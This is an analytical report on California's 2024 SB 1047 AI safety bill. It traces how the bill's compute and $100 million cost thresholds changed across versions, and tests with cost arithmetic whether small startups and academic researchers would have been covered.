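# Whether California's SB 1047 would have covered small startups and academic researchers

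## What SB 1047 was and how it decided who was covered

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, an announcement from his office, names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. The Assembly, the state's lower house, passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

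Much of the argument over the bill concerned who it covered. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told his opponents, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), that its requirements fell on "only large labs, not startups". Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, argued that the bill's threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the tech giants, and that startups, academics and small developers would bear the burden (Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*). Amendments in June raised a further worry by giving a new state office the power to change one of the thresholds later. No court or agency ever applied the bill, so testing these claims means reading its text and doing some arithmetic.

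### What a covered developer had to do

As sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) put most of its duties on developers of "covered models", those large enough to meet the bill's triggers. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside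 auditor every year. It had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

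That is a serious load for a company of ten people, which is why the question of coverage mattered so much. Almost nobody else had duties. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* names one other group, the operators of very large computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing to train a covered model. It adds that a developer's contractors could not retaliate against whistleblowers. (It might have added the auditors, whom the bill forbade to misrepresent material facts in their reports.)

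### Twelve versions of one bill

The legislature published twelve versions of the bill in seven months. The dates below come from the legislative tracker LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and the division of versions between the two houses comes from LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

| Stage | Versions | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1 | February 7 |
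| Amended in the Senate | 5 | March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30, May 16 |
| Amended in the Assembly | 5 | June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19, August 22 |
| Enrolled (sent to the governor) | 1 | September 3 |

Whether SB 1047 would have covered a startup can depend on the version of the bill, because the coverage rules changed along the way. For example, a startup might have used a fifth of the computing power named in the bill to train a model that matched the performance of the largest AI companies' 2024 models. The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), could have covered that startup through a clause on models with similar performance. The enrolled bill had no such clause, and the same startup would have had no duties under it.

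A fair test therefore compares each speaker's claims with the version of the bill in print at the time. Midha's interview appeared on June 19, one day before the June 5 version was replaced. Wiener's letter to the two firms is dated July 1, when the June 20 version was in print, two days before the next amendments. He had been more cautious in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024), dated May 20 and so written under the May 16 version. There he claimed only that the "vast majority" of AI startups would avoid the requirements. He also acknowledged good-faith concerns that the wording could burden smaller developers and academic researchers, and promised to look at changes.

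Supporters could also confuse different versions of the bill. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an undated question-and-answer page in favour of the bill, first describes covered models as those above a computing threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. Further down, it describes them as models above the computing threshold "and other models with similar capabilities". A small developer with an efficient model could be covered under the second description but not the first.

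### Training, fine-tuning, FLOP and open weights

The AI models that SB 1047 addressed consist largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process over an enormous body of data. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The bill's main threshold was 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

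The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations was a total, which is easy to mistake for a speed because engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second. Midha explained the term correctly in his interview, but a16z's interviewer had introduced the threshold as a number of operations "per second", and then suggested that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have met the bill's parameters. At ten billion operations a second, a generous figure for a home computer of that decade, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than 300 million years.

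Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on additional data, usually a far smaller amount, to fit the model to a particular job. The enrolled bill applied the term only to covered models and their derivatives, so adjusting a smaller model fell outside its definition. Asking a model questions, or building a product on one without changing its weights, is neither training nor fine-tuning.

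A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A startup or university laboratory that will never train a large model may still depend on one that someone else has released.

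### A test of models, with no test of companies

The enrolled bill determined coverage in two steps. The first was to check whether the model's initial training used more than 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. (A separate trigger applied to very heavy fine-tuning of a model that was already covered.) The second was to identify the developer, which the bill defined as the "person" that performed the training. *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, shows that "person" was defined broadly, including individuals, partnerships, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". A private university plainly fits this definition, while a state university fits less plainly because it is arguably a governmental body.

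These definitions do not refer to headcount, age, revenue or funding. The introduced text had no company-size test either, although it defined a developer more loosely, as a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. The opening findings in both texts included the aim of keeping AI innovation and computing accessible to "academic researchers and startups, in addition to large companies", but this statement did not exempt anyone.

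SB 1047 had no size test, so a five-person company whose training run passed both thresholds would have had every duty described above. A corporation with 100,000 employees would have had none of a developer's duties if it trained only smaller models. When Wiener wrote "only large labs, not startups", he was inferring that training at this scale cost too much for any startup to do it, since the bill did not exempt startups. Whether he was right depends on what such a run cost and who could pay for it.

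### From compute to dollars

Anyone who knows how fast a chip works and what it costs to rent can turn a quantity of FLOP into a price:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the chip's speed under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Multiplying the peak by the utilisation and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the FLOP one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying the chip-hours by the hourly rental price gives the cost.

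Take the H100, a Nvidia chip in wide use for training in 2024, with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Assume 40 percent utilisation and a rent of $2.50 an hour. For the bill's main threshold:

10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 70.2 million chip-hours

70.2 million × $2.50 ≈ $175.5 million

Ten thousand of these chips running continuously would need about 293 days to finish. Cost is proportional to compute, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17.5 million and a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost under $2 million.

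These inputs are working assumptions for 2024 and do not come from the bill. Utilisation and rent are the least certain, so it helps to see how much the cost of 10^26 FLOP changes with them.

| Utilisation | At $2.00 an hour | At $2.50 an hour | At $4.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $187 million | $234 million | $374 million |
| 40% | $140 million | $176 million | $281 million |
| 50% | $112 million | $140 million | $225 million |

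Every cost in the table is above $100 million, though the lowest is only slightly above it. At 40 percent utilisation, the cost drops below $100 million once the rent falls under about $1.42 an hour. The table thus supports the claim Senator Scott Wiener's office made at the February launch, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that a model meeting the threshold "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". But at the time the figure was a prediction about the market, and the bill as introduced contained no minimum cost.

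Where the enrolled bill used a dollar figure, it required the developer to reasonably assess the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid. A laboratory with its own chips, a startup with a steep discount and a university with donated machine time would all have had to price the run at the market rate. Salaries and data purchases were excluded because only computing costs counted. Penalties were calculated in a similar way, so the maximum for the $175.5 million run above would have been about $17.5 million for a first violation and $53 million for a later one.

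The enrolled bill's rule on computing clusters applied to those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is the combined peak of roughly 101,000 H100 chips. A startup's own server room would have fallen far below that threshold.

### Covered and affected

A developer was covered if the bill gave it legal duties. A person or company was affected if the bill changed what covered developers did in a way that had consequences for that person or company, whether or not it had duties itself. Suppose a startup builds its product on a large laboratory's open-weight model, and the laboratory keeps its next model closed because it is worried about liability. The startup has nothing to file and the Attorney General has no case against it, but it is affected because it can't build on the next model's weights.

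The bill's text created some of these channels. Under the February version, developers of certain covered models had to "provide reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models", meaning models that others make by copying or modifying the original. A small firm adapting such a model could have faced new terms of use even though the state wasn't regulating it directly. Similarly, operators of computing clusters would have been responsible for identity checks, but their customers would have had to provide the information.

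Opponents and supporters often talked past each other because they did not separate whom the bill covered from whom it would have affected. The AI Alliance, a group of technology developers and adopters that favours open innovation, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill would "lower access to the field's cutting edge" and so defeat its stated aim of keeping AI accessible to researchers and startups. This is a claim about effects, and it could be true even if no startup had a legal duty under the bill. The bill's text and a price per chip-hour are mostly enough to determine who was covered, but judging who would have been affected requires a forecast of how a few large laboratories would have behaved under a law that never took effect.

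## February to May 2024: a performance test with no cost floor

The definition of a covered model debated in spring 2024 contained no dollar figure. The California Legislature's February text applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". It also applied to any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks commonly used to compare leading models. Industry best practices and "relevant standard setting organizations" would determine whether performance was similar. A model that fell short on one benchmark still counted if it was "of otherwise similar general capability", a phrase the bill did not define.

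Amendments on March 20 dropped the general-capability wording and rewrote the performance test. The new clause applied to a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The redraft mistakenly left "in 2024" beside the plain compute threshold as well, which, read literally, limited that threshold to training done that year. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, the words should have come out and Wiener had agreed to remove them. The California Legislature's April 8 version deleted them from the compute threshold and kept them in the similar-performance clause, where they mattered much more. The clause kept this wording until June 5, when Wiener removed it in amendments that MultiState's *California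 Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked to industry concerns.

The March rewrite also removed the only hint about who would judge performance. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used" and said the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity". Wiener promised to work on it.

A developer near the line would also have had to estimate the benchmark scores of a 10^26 FLOP model before training, when the first duties began to apply. Wiener told the committee that the largest models to date had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP, so nobody in the spring of 2024 could look those scores up. The estimate would have been rough because, according to Wiener, average performance follows compute predictably, but performance on any individual task does so less reliably.

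### How a fixed standard becomes cheaper to meet

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, for instance through better model designs and training data. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss a growing number of capable models. The committee gave this as the reason for the similar-performance clause.

The clause risked covering small developers because it fixed the standard at what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024, while the compute needed to reach that standard would keep falling. The bill set no minimum cost, so the amount of compute that triggered coverage would fall too.

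Suppose that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. Three years of progress divide the 2024 requirement by 3 × 3 × 3, so a model trained in 2027 would need:

10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

At the earlier estimate of about $175.5 million for 10^26 FLOP, the 2027 model would cost:

$175.5 million / 27 ≈ $6.5 million

The threefold rate is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, published in March 2024 by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field. They found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from five months to fourteen, which over three years puts the 2027 cost between about $1.2 million and about $30 million. They measured how well models predict text, using data from 2012 to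 2023, whereas the clause depended on benchmarks of general performance in later years. Assuming that the compute needed halves every year gives a reasonable cautious case to set beside the threefold rate.

| Year of training | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Cost | Compute needed if it halves each year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $175.5 million | 10^26 | $175.5 million |
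| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $58.5 million | 5.0 × 10^25 | $87.8 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $19.5 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | $43.9 million |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $6.5 million | 1.25 × 10^25 | $21.9 million |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $2.2 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | $11.0 million |

These costs are based on 2024 computing prices. If the price per operation also halved by 2027, the $6.5 million cost would fall to about $3.3 million.

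At either rate, the cost is below $100 million by 2025. The clause would not have covered small companies immediately, since $40 million is still a lot to spend on one training run. By 2027, a startup could have paid for the run with a single good funding round at the threefold rate, and a well-funded startup could have afforded it at the slower rate. A startup that never trained its own large model from scratch would have stayed outside the clause regardless of the rate of progress.

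University laboratories were further from being covered. The committee quoted a Washington Post report that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 GPUs, the chips used for training, for all of its work. If all 68 were H100s running continuously at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The group would need about 118 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and more than four years to reach the 3.7 × 10^24 of the 2027 example. A one-year run on those chips would not have met the performance standard until about 2029 if the compute requirement fell to a third each year, or 2031 if it halved each year.

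A laboratory with access to outside computing could have been covered sooner. The bill proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research, and it allowed operators of commercial clusters to give academic institutions free or discounted access. Because the bill had no cost floor, compute donated to a university counted in full.

### The limited duty exemption

The February text excused the developer of a covered model from most of the bill's duties if it could make a "positive safety determination". The April 16 version renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. Until then, every developer of a covered model had to work out whether it could make the determination.

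The standard stayed much the same. The developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it could enable a critical harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model.

This was demanding because the developer had to allow for a "reasonable margin for safety" and for whatever other people might do to the model after training. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The baseline was also awkward, because it assumed no access to any covered model. A startup in 2027 could not have defended its model by pointing out that several equally capable older models were already public, since those would have been covered models too.

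By April, a developer could take a shortcut to the exemption if its model would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and had no greater general capability. The reference model could be a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had the exemption.

Comparison with a noncovered model would have been nearly useless to an efficient small developer. Its own model would have been covered because it was likely to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, and a noncovered model was by definition not expected to reach that level, so the developer's model could hardly score lower on everything. The option made more sense for a company that had used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a disappointing model. A small developer would have needed an exempt model for comparison, so its costs depended on whether another developer's model had already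 qualified for an exemption.

A developer's duties depended on when it qualified for an exemption. A developer that qualified before training could skip the security measures, the shutdown capability and the written safety protocol. One that did not had to put all of these in place, train the model, and then test it to see whether it qualified.

In both cases the developer had to send the Frontier Model Division, a new state office created by the bill, a certification under penalty of perjury giving the basis for its conclusion. If it qualified only after training, it also had to describe its tests and their results. The division could charge a filing fee to cover its costs. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. By April the bill also protected good-faith errors in claims made before training, if the developer reported the error within 30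 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. A university that published its weights and learned of a dangerous use six months later would have missed that deadline.

The developer of an exempt model would still have had to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours and, if it sold access to the model, publish a uniform price schedule.

Under this version of the bill, a startup or university could probably have used the exemption cheaply only after a large laboratory had obtained it for a stronger model. The small developer could then have compared scores, filed the certification and paid the fee. The first developer at a given level of performance would have needed specialist testing for biological and cyber risks, measured against a safety margin that the bill left undefined. The committee thought most developers would likely be unable to make the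 determination before training, though it had the most powerful models in mind.

Industry groups objected to the same vagueness. In a coalition letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) published in May, they complained that nobody could tell how close to a hazardous capability was too close, or what margin was reasonable. The wording was as vague as they said. The California Legislature's June 5 version replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. An analysis for the California Assembly later proposed eliminating the exemption. *thoughts on sb 1047* regretted its removal, arguing that this made the bill more costly without improving safety.

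### The critics' claims and the replies

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the performance test meant in practice. It also said the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and the bill would impose significant costs on efficient but responsible models. The committee acknowledged that the test was unclear. The prediction of obsolescence is vague, but the projection above partly supports it, since by 2025 a developer might have met the performance standard for well under $100 million. Whether the costs would have been significant for a small developer depended largely on the exemption.

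Wiener replied that the requirements applied only to "a very small handful" of developers training the largest models, "today costing in excess of $100 million", and that the vast majority of AI startups, and all developers of AI applications, would have no new duties. This was sound in the spring of 2024. At 2024 levels of efficiency, matching a 10^26 FLOP model took roughly 10^26 FLOP, though an unusually efficient developer might have managed with less. The bill's definition of a developer also expressly excluded "an application developer using sourced models". But the first claim depended on the word "today", because nothing in the text would have kept the cost above $100 million. The second claim is safer, since most startups would have had no reason to train such a model in 2027 either.

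Other accounts dropped the qualification. Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, wrote to the committee that the law "doesn't burden smaller AI startups", which is broader than the text supports. The law firm Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (February 8, 2024) gave the same $100 million figure as Wiener's launch announcement. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* also applied that figure to models with similar capabilities. Those were the models whose cost would fall, so a reader of that page would have wrongly concluded that the bill had a cost floor.

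Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models and the "derivative models" built on them, and that this would lead to fewer independent ones. The bill's main duties did apply only to covered models that were not derivatives, so a startup that adapted a large laboratory's model would have had lighter duties than one that trained an equally capable model itself. Hardly any startups could choose between the two in 2024. More would have been able to by 2027, and some might well have chosen to adapt. The association's conclusion that the bill would freeze "model innovation in its place" goes far beyond what the bill's wording can establish.

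Two of the industry coalition's complaints were weaker. It said developers faced a catch-22 because they could not train a model without a safety determination and could not make the determination without training the model. The committee answered that a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it could not, it could still train the model under the safeguards, so long as no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The coalition also claimed that the definition covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". But most of the duties did not apply to derivative models, and the definition of a developer excluded end-users and application developers. Firms that changed a covered model's weights themselves may still have had some duties, because a few provisions, such as the one on incident reports, applied to developers of covered models without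 excluding derivatives.

The coalition got part of what it wanted on guidance. The bill would have required developers to take account of "covered guidance", which at first included the standards of unnamed standard-setting bodies and practices recognised by academic experts. The California Legislature's April 16 version cut both but kept the best practices of developers of "comparable models", so a startup covered by the performance test would have had to keep up with safety work that much larger companies were doing.

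Developers of open-weight models had more reason to worry about this text. Without the exemption, a developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to prevent anyone from using its model to create a derivative that caused critical harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a university that has published its weights can do neither. The developer also had to be able to shut down copies on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and the bill did not specify which person. Read literally, this included copies on strangers' machines. The June 5 version limited the requirement to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. Until then, a startup or university that had trained a covered model and wanted to publish its weights would, in practice, have needed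 the exemption.

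## June 2024: the $100 million floor and who could reach it

On June 5, 2024, Wiener amended the bill so that small developers would no longer be covered for building an efficient model. He deleted the similar-performance clause and added a cost condition. The amended bill covered a model only if training it used more than 10^26 FLOP and that much computing would cost more than $100 million. MultiState noted that the compute figure matched the one in the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The dollar figure was new to the bill's text.

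The May version would have covered the startup from the earlier projection, which in 2027 matches a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 for about $6.5 million. The June version would not have, because the startup's model would have used 1/27 of the threshold compute and cost 1/15 of the $100 million floor.

The change also helped startups as customers, because the identity checks at very large computing clusters applied to anyone using enough computing to train a covered model. Under the May text, an order worth a few million dollars might eventually have triggered those checks. After June 5, only an order worth more than $100 million could. The same amendments based the maximum penalty on the market price of the computing alone, instead of all non-labour development costs, including any data the company bought.

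Wiener later told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that he had added the dollar condition to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups". According to MultiState, some supporters of regulation objected that limiting the bill to the best-financed models would weaken its purpose and shorten its useful life. Their objection had some basis, because the new definition would have reached fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper, whereas the old one would have reached further every year.

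### Pricing a training run

The cost rule counted only computing, priced at market rates, so a discount could not exempt a startup from the bill. At the earlier estimate of $175.5 million for 10^26 FLOP, a startup with a discount of more than 43 percent could have paid less than $100 million for a run just over the compute threshold and still been covered.

The June 5 version referred to prices "at the time of training", which is unclear for a run that lasts most of a year. Suppose the rent for an H100 fell from $1.60 an hour to $1.30 during the run. Then 10^26 FLOP would cost about $112 million at the opening price and $91 million at the closing price, so the choice of date would decide whether the bill covered the developer. An Assembly committee analysis that the California Legislature published for a June 18 hearing proposed using the price "at the start of training" instead. The bill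 contained that wording when the law firm Orrick (2024) described it on July 19. Using the starting price suited the bill because its first duties applied before training began.

The bill did not explain how to calculate an average market price. Cloud companies charge different rates for different chips and usually charge less per hour for a long commitment than for a short rental. If H100s cost $1.30 an hour on a long contract and $2.00 on demand, 10^26 FLOP costs $91 million at the contract rate and $140 million at the on-demand rate. The developer had to make its own reasonable assessment of the cost. No official had to approve it in advance, though the Attorney General could have challenged it in court.

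The June 5 version required the Frontier Model Division to publish guidance on whether a model was covered, but gave it until July 1, 2026 to do so. A company planning a training run in 2025 might not have had the guidance in time.

Starting January 1, 2026, the $100 million floor would have risen each year with the California consumer price index. At 3 percent inflation, it would have reached $103 million in 2026 and about $106 million in 2027. Computing usually gets cheaper, so the floor would have risen while the cost of a given training run fell. The bill that the legislature passed kept the floor, and the state agency could not adjust it, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

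### Failed runs and second attempts

Developers sometimes need several attempts to train a model, and the bill had no rule for adding them up. A company might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a failed run, discard the weights, and use the same amount on a successful one. The successful run alone would cost about $105 million, enough to meet the cost condition, but would fall below the compute threshold. Together, the two runs would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $211 million, enough to meet both conditions.

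Counting only the successful run fits the wording better, since the definition referred to the computing used to train the model, and the discarded run produced a different set of weights. Small test runs should not count for the same reason. A run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy is harder to classify, because the final weights still reflect some of the early training.

Later training raised a similar problem. The June 5 version defined fine-tuning as training on new data after a model "has finished its initial training", but left the developer to work out when that point came. A company might train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and add another 6 × 10^25 a year later. In ordinary language, it has used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train that model, but it could argue that the second stage was fine-tuning and did not count towards the threshold. It is hard to say whether that argument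 would have succeeded. The start-of-training wording also did not settle which year's prices to use in such a case.

Developers would also have had to predict the size of a run before starting it. A company might plan for 9 × 10^25 FLOP, find that the model was still improving, and continue to 1.1 × 10^26. It would then have a covered model without the safety protocol that the bill required before training. A cautious company planning a run near the threshold would probably have written one anyway.

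These gaps hardly matter except for a company with a very large computing budget. Even if every failed run and later stage counted, the total compute still had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and be worth more than $100 million.

### Which condition mattered at 2024 prices

At $2.50 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, $100 million bought about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This was well short of 10^26, so the compute threshold was harder to meet than the dollar floor. A startup could have spent $150 million on a single run and had no duties. The dollar floor would have mattered only below the earlier break-even rent of about $1.42 an hour.

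| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute a covered run had to exceed | Cost at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $281 million | 10^26 | $281 million |
| $2.50 | $176 million | 10^26 | $176 million |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | $100 million |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | $100 million |

A faster chip has the same effect as a lower rent if it reduces the price per operation.

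Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had made a lower rough estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP a few months before the amendment. The formula used here gives almost the same figure at $2.50 per chip-hour if every chip runs at its full rated speed throughout, which does not happen in real training runs. If $70 million had been right, the dollar floor would have applied immediately, and a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered. Under either estimate, no developer could be covered for a run costing less than $100 million.

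The June 5 amendment changed little for a company training a model that summer, when matching a 10^26 FLOP model still cost more than $100 million on most assumptions. It would help startups mainly in later years, because removing the similar-performance clause protected them if training became more efficient, and the $100 million floor protected them if computing became cheaper.

The Assembly committee acknowledged in its analysis, in the California Legislature's records, that 10^26 FLOP might one day cost less than $100 million while models of that size proved dangerous. In that case, the committee wrote, the legislature might have to change the floor.

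### The largest models of mid-2024

The committee estimated in June, as Wiener had in the spring, that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed for the bill to cover them. Wiener wrote on July 1 that no publicly released model had used 10^26 FLOP.

By August the gap was smaller. Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated August 2, drew on Epoch AI's data to count at least three models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. (The firm compared their total training compute with the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, which was a separate test.)

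Meta published both the training compute and the chip time for Llama 3.1 405B, so the model can be used to check the cost estimates. Training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.8 million H100-hours, which would cost about $77 million at $2.50 an hour. One of the richest companies in the world had therefore released a leading model that used less than half the threshold compute and, at that rental price, also fell below the $100 million cost floor.

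### Y Combinator and ordinary software

On June 21, Y Combinator sent two Assembly committee chairs a letter opposing the bill. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that more than 140 AI startup founders had signed it. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* described the signatories as companies, in fields including healthcare and finance. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter had come together in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech".

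The bill changed on June 20, so some signatories may have been reading the June 5 version. Both versions covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million, so it doesn't matter here which one they read.

Y Combinator warned in a letter that courts could "easily interpret SB 1047 to apply to even pedestrian software", according to Wiener, who quoted the letter in his reply. Y Combinator gave Google's search algorithm and social media recommendation algorithms as examples of existing software the bill might reach.

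The warning had some basis in the bill's definition of an artificial intelligence model, which included any engineered or machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A spam filter or a program that chooses the next video to show someone would arguably fit. But developers had duties under the bill only if their models also passed the training thresholds, and most ordinary software involves no training.

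Recommendation systems are a better example for Y Combinator, since companies often retrain them on new data and the bill set no period over which to add up the computing. Even if all the retraining counted toward the threshold, a startup continuously retraining a single recommendation model on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Google or Meta could reach it much sooner, but a large company's search engine reaching the threshold would not make a startup a covered developer.

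Wiener's answer on the thresholds was correct, but his objection that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model" was weaker. The bill's title contained the words "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models", and the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division. Its term for the models it would have regulated was "covered model", but it was understandable for a founder to call them frontier models.

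The letter also claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The June versions required covered developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, but an honest mistake was not perjury, and a founder without a covered model had nothing to certify. Wiener told Politico that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison". This was a slight overstatement, because an executive who knowingly lied in a certification could have been prosecuted. In his July letter, Wiener said more carefully that the criminal risk applied only to people who intentionally lie to the government.

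Y Combinator had a better argument when it questioned whether 10^26 FLOP would remain a good measure of a model's abilities or risks. That is a problem with the bill's design, but it did not make coverage uncertain for a startup training on a few hundred chips, which would have needed decades to reach the threshold.

### Did early-stage startups routinely spend $100 million?

Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that startups were safe because the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. In its August 2 letter, the firm called that threshold "largely meaningless" and wrote that "even early-stage AI startups have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold".

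The July 3 version of the bill, then in print, still defined a covered model by both computing power and cost, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained. A startup could therefore spend more than $100 million on training without becoming a covered developer.

As evidence, the firm wrote that many AI startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised "well over $100 million" from investors to train their models. It cited an April Wall Street Journal article about cash-rich AI startups. In that passage of the letter, the firm did not name a startup or give the cost of a single training run. It also mentioned the expense of data, which the bill's cost rule excluded.

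Money raised can be several times the cost of a company's largest run. The company has to pay its staff, run experiments and serve its customers, and it may train several models before it raises money again. To see how much this matters, suppose a startup raises $200 million, spends 70 percent of it on computing, and puts a third of the computing budget into its largest run:

$200 million × 0.70 × 1/3 ≈ $47 million

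$47 million / $175.5 million × 10^26 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

These proportions are invented, but they assign a fairly large share of the money to computing. At the same proportions, a startup would have to raise about $750 million before its largest run reached 10^26 FLOP. A company that spent everything on one model could reach that threshold with less, but it would still need at least $175.5 million for computing at these prices.

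The firm's own figures make "routinely" very hard to defend. It could identify only three models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an amount of computing worth about $53 million, and they were made by Google, Meta and OpenAI. If early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on single runs, dozens of larger models would have to be missing from Epoch AI's data. Some companies keep their training compute secret, so the data could easily lack one or two models, but a gap of dozens would be surprising.

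The letter also cited a count of more than 40 models trained with over 10^23 FLOP in 2023. That amount of compute is a thousandth of the bill's threshold and costs about $175,000 at the rental price used here. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from a venture-capital group that also opposed the bill, counted more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised money since 2020. If just 1 percent of them had trained a model above the threshold, there would have been at least 42 such companies, but Wiener and the Assembly committee knew of no model that large from anyone.

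Two young companies later gave training costs for their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, put the cost of the official training of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Both figures are self-reported, and neither company was a typical startup. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars by then, so companies at a much earlier stage were even less likely to be routinely spending more than it did on a single model.

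The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a particular model. Andreessen Horowitz might have meant a company's total spending on training over several years, which may well have passed $100 million at some startups. But that total did not determine who was covered, so the claim did not rebut Wiener's point.

### "Only large labs, not startups"

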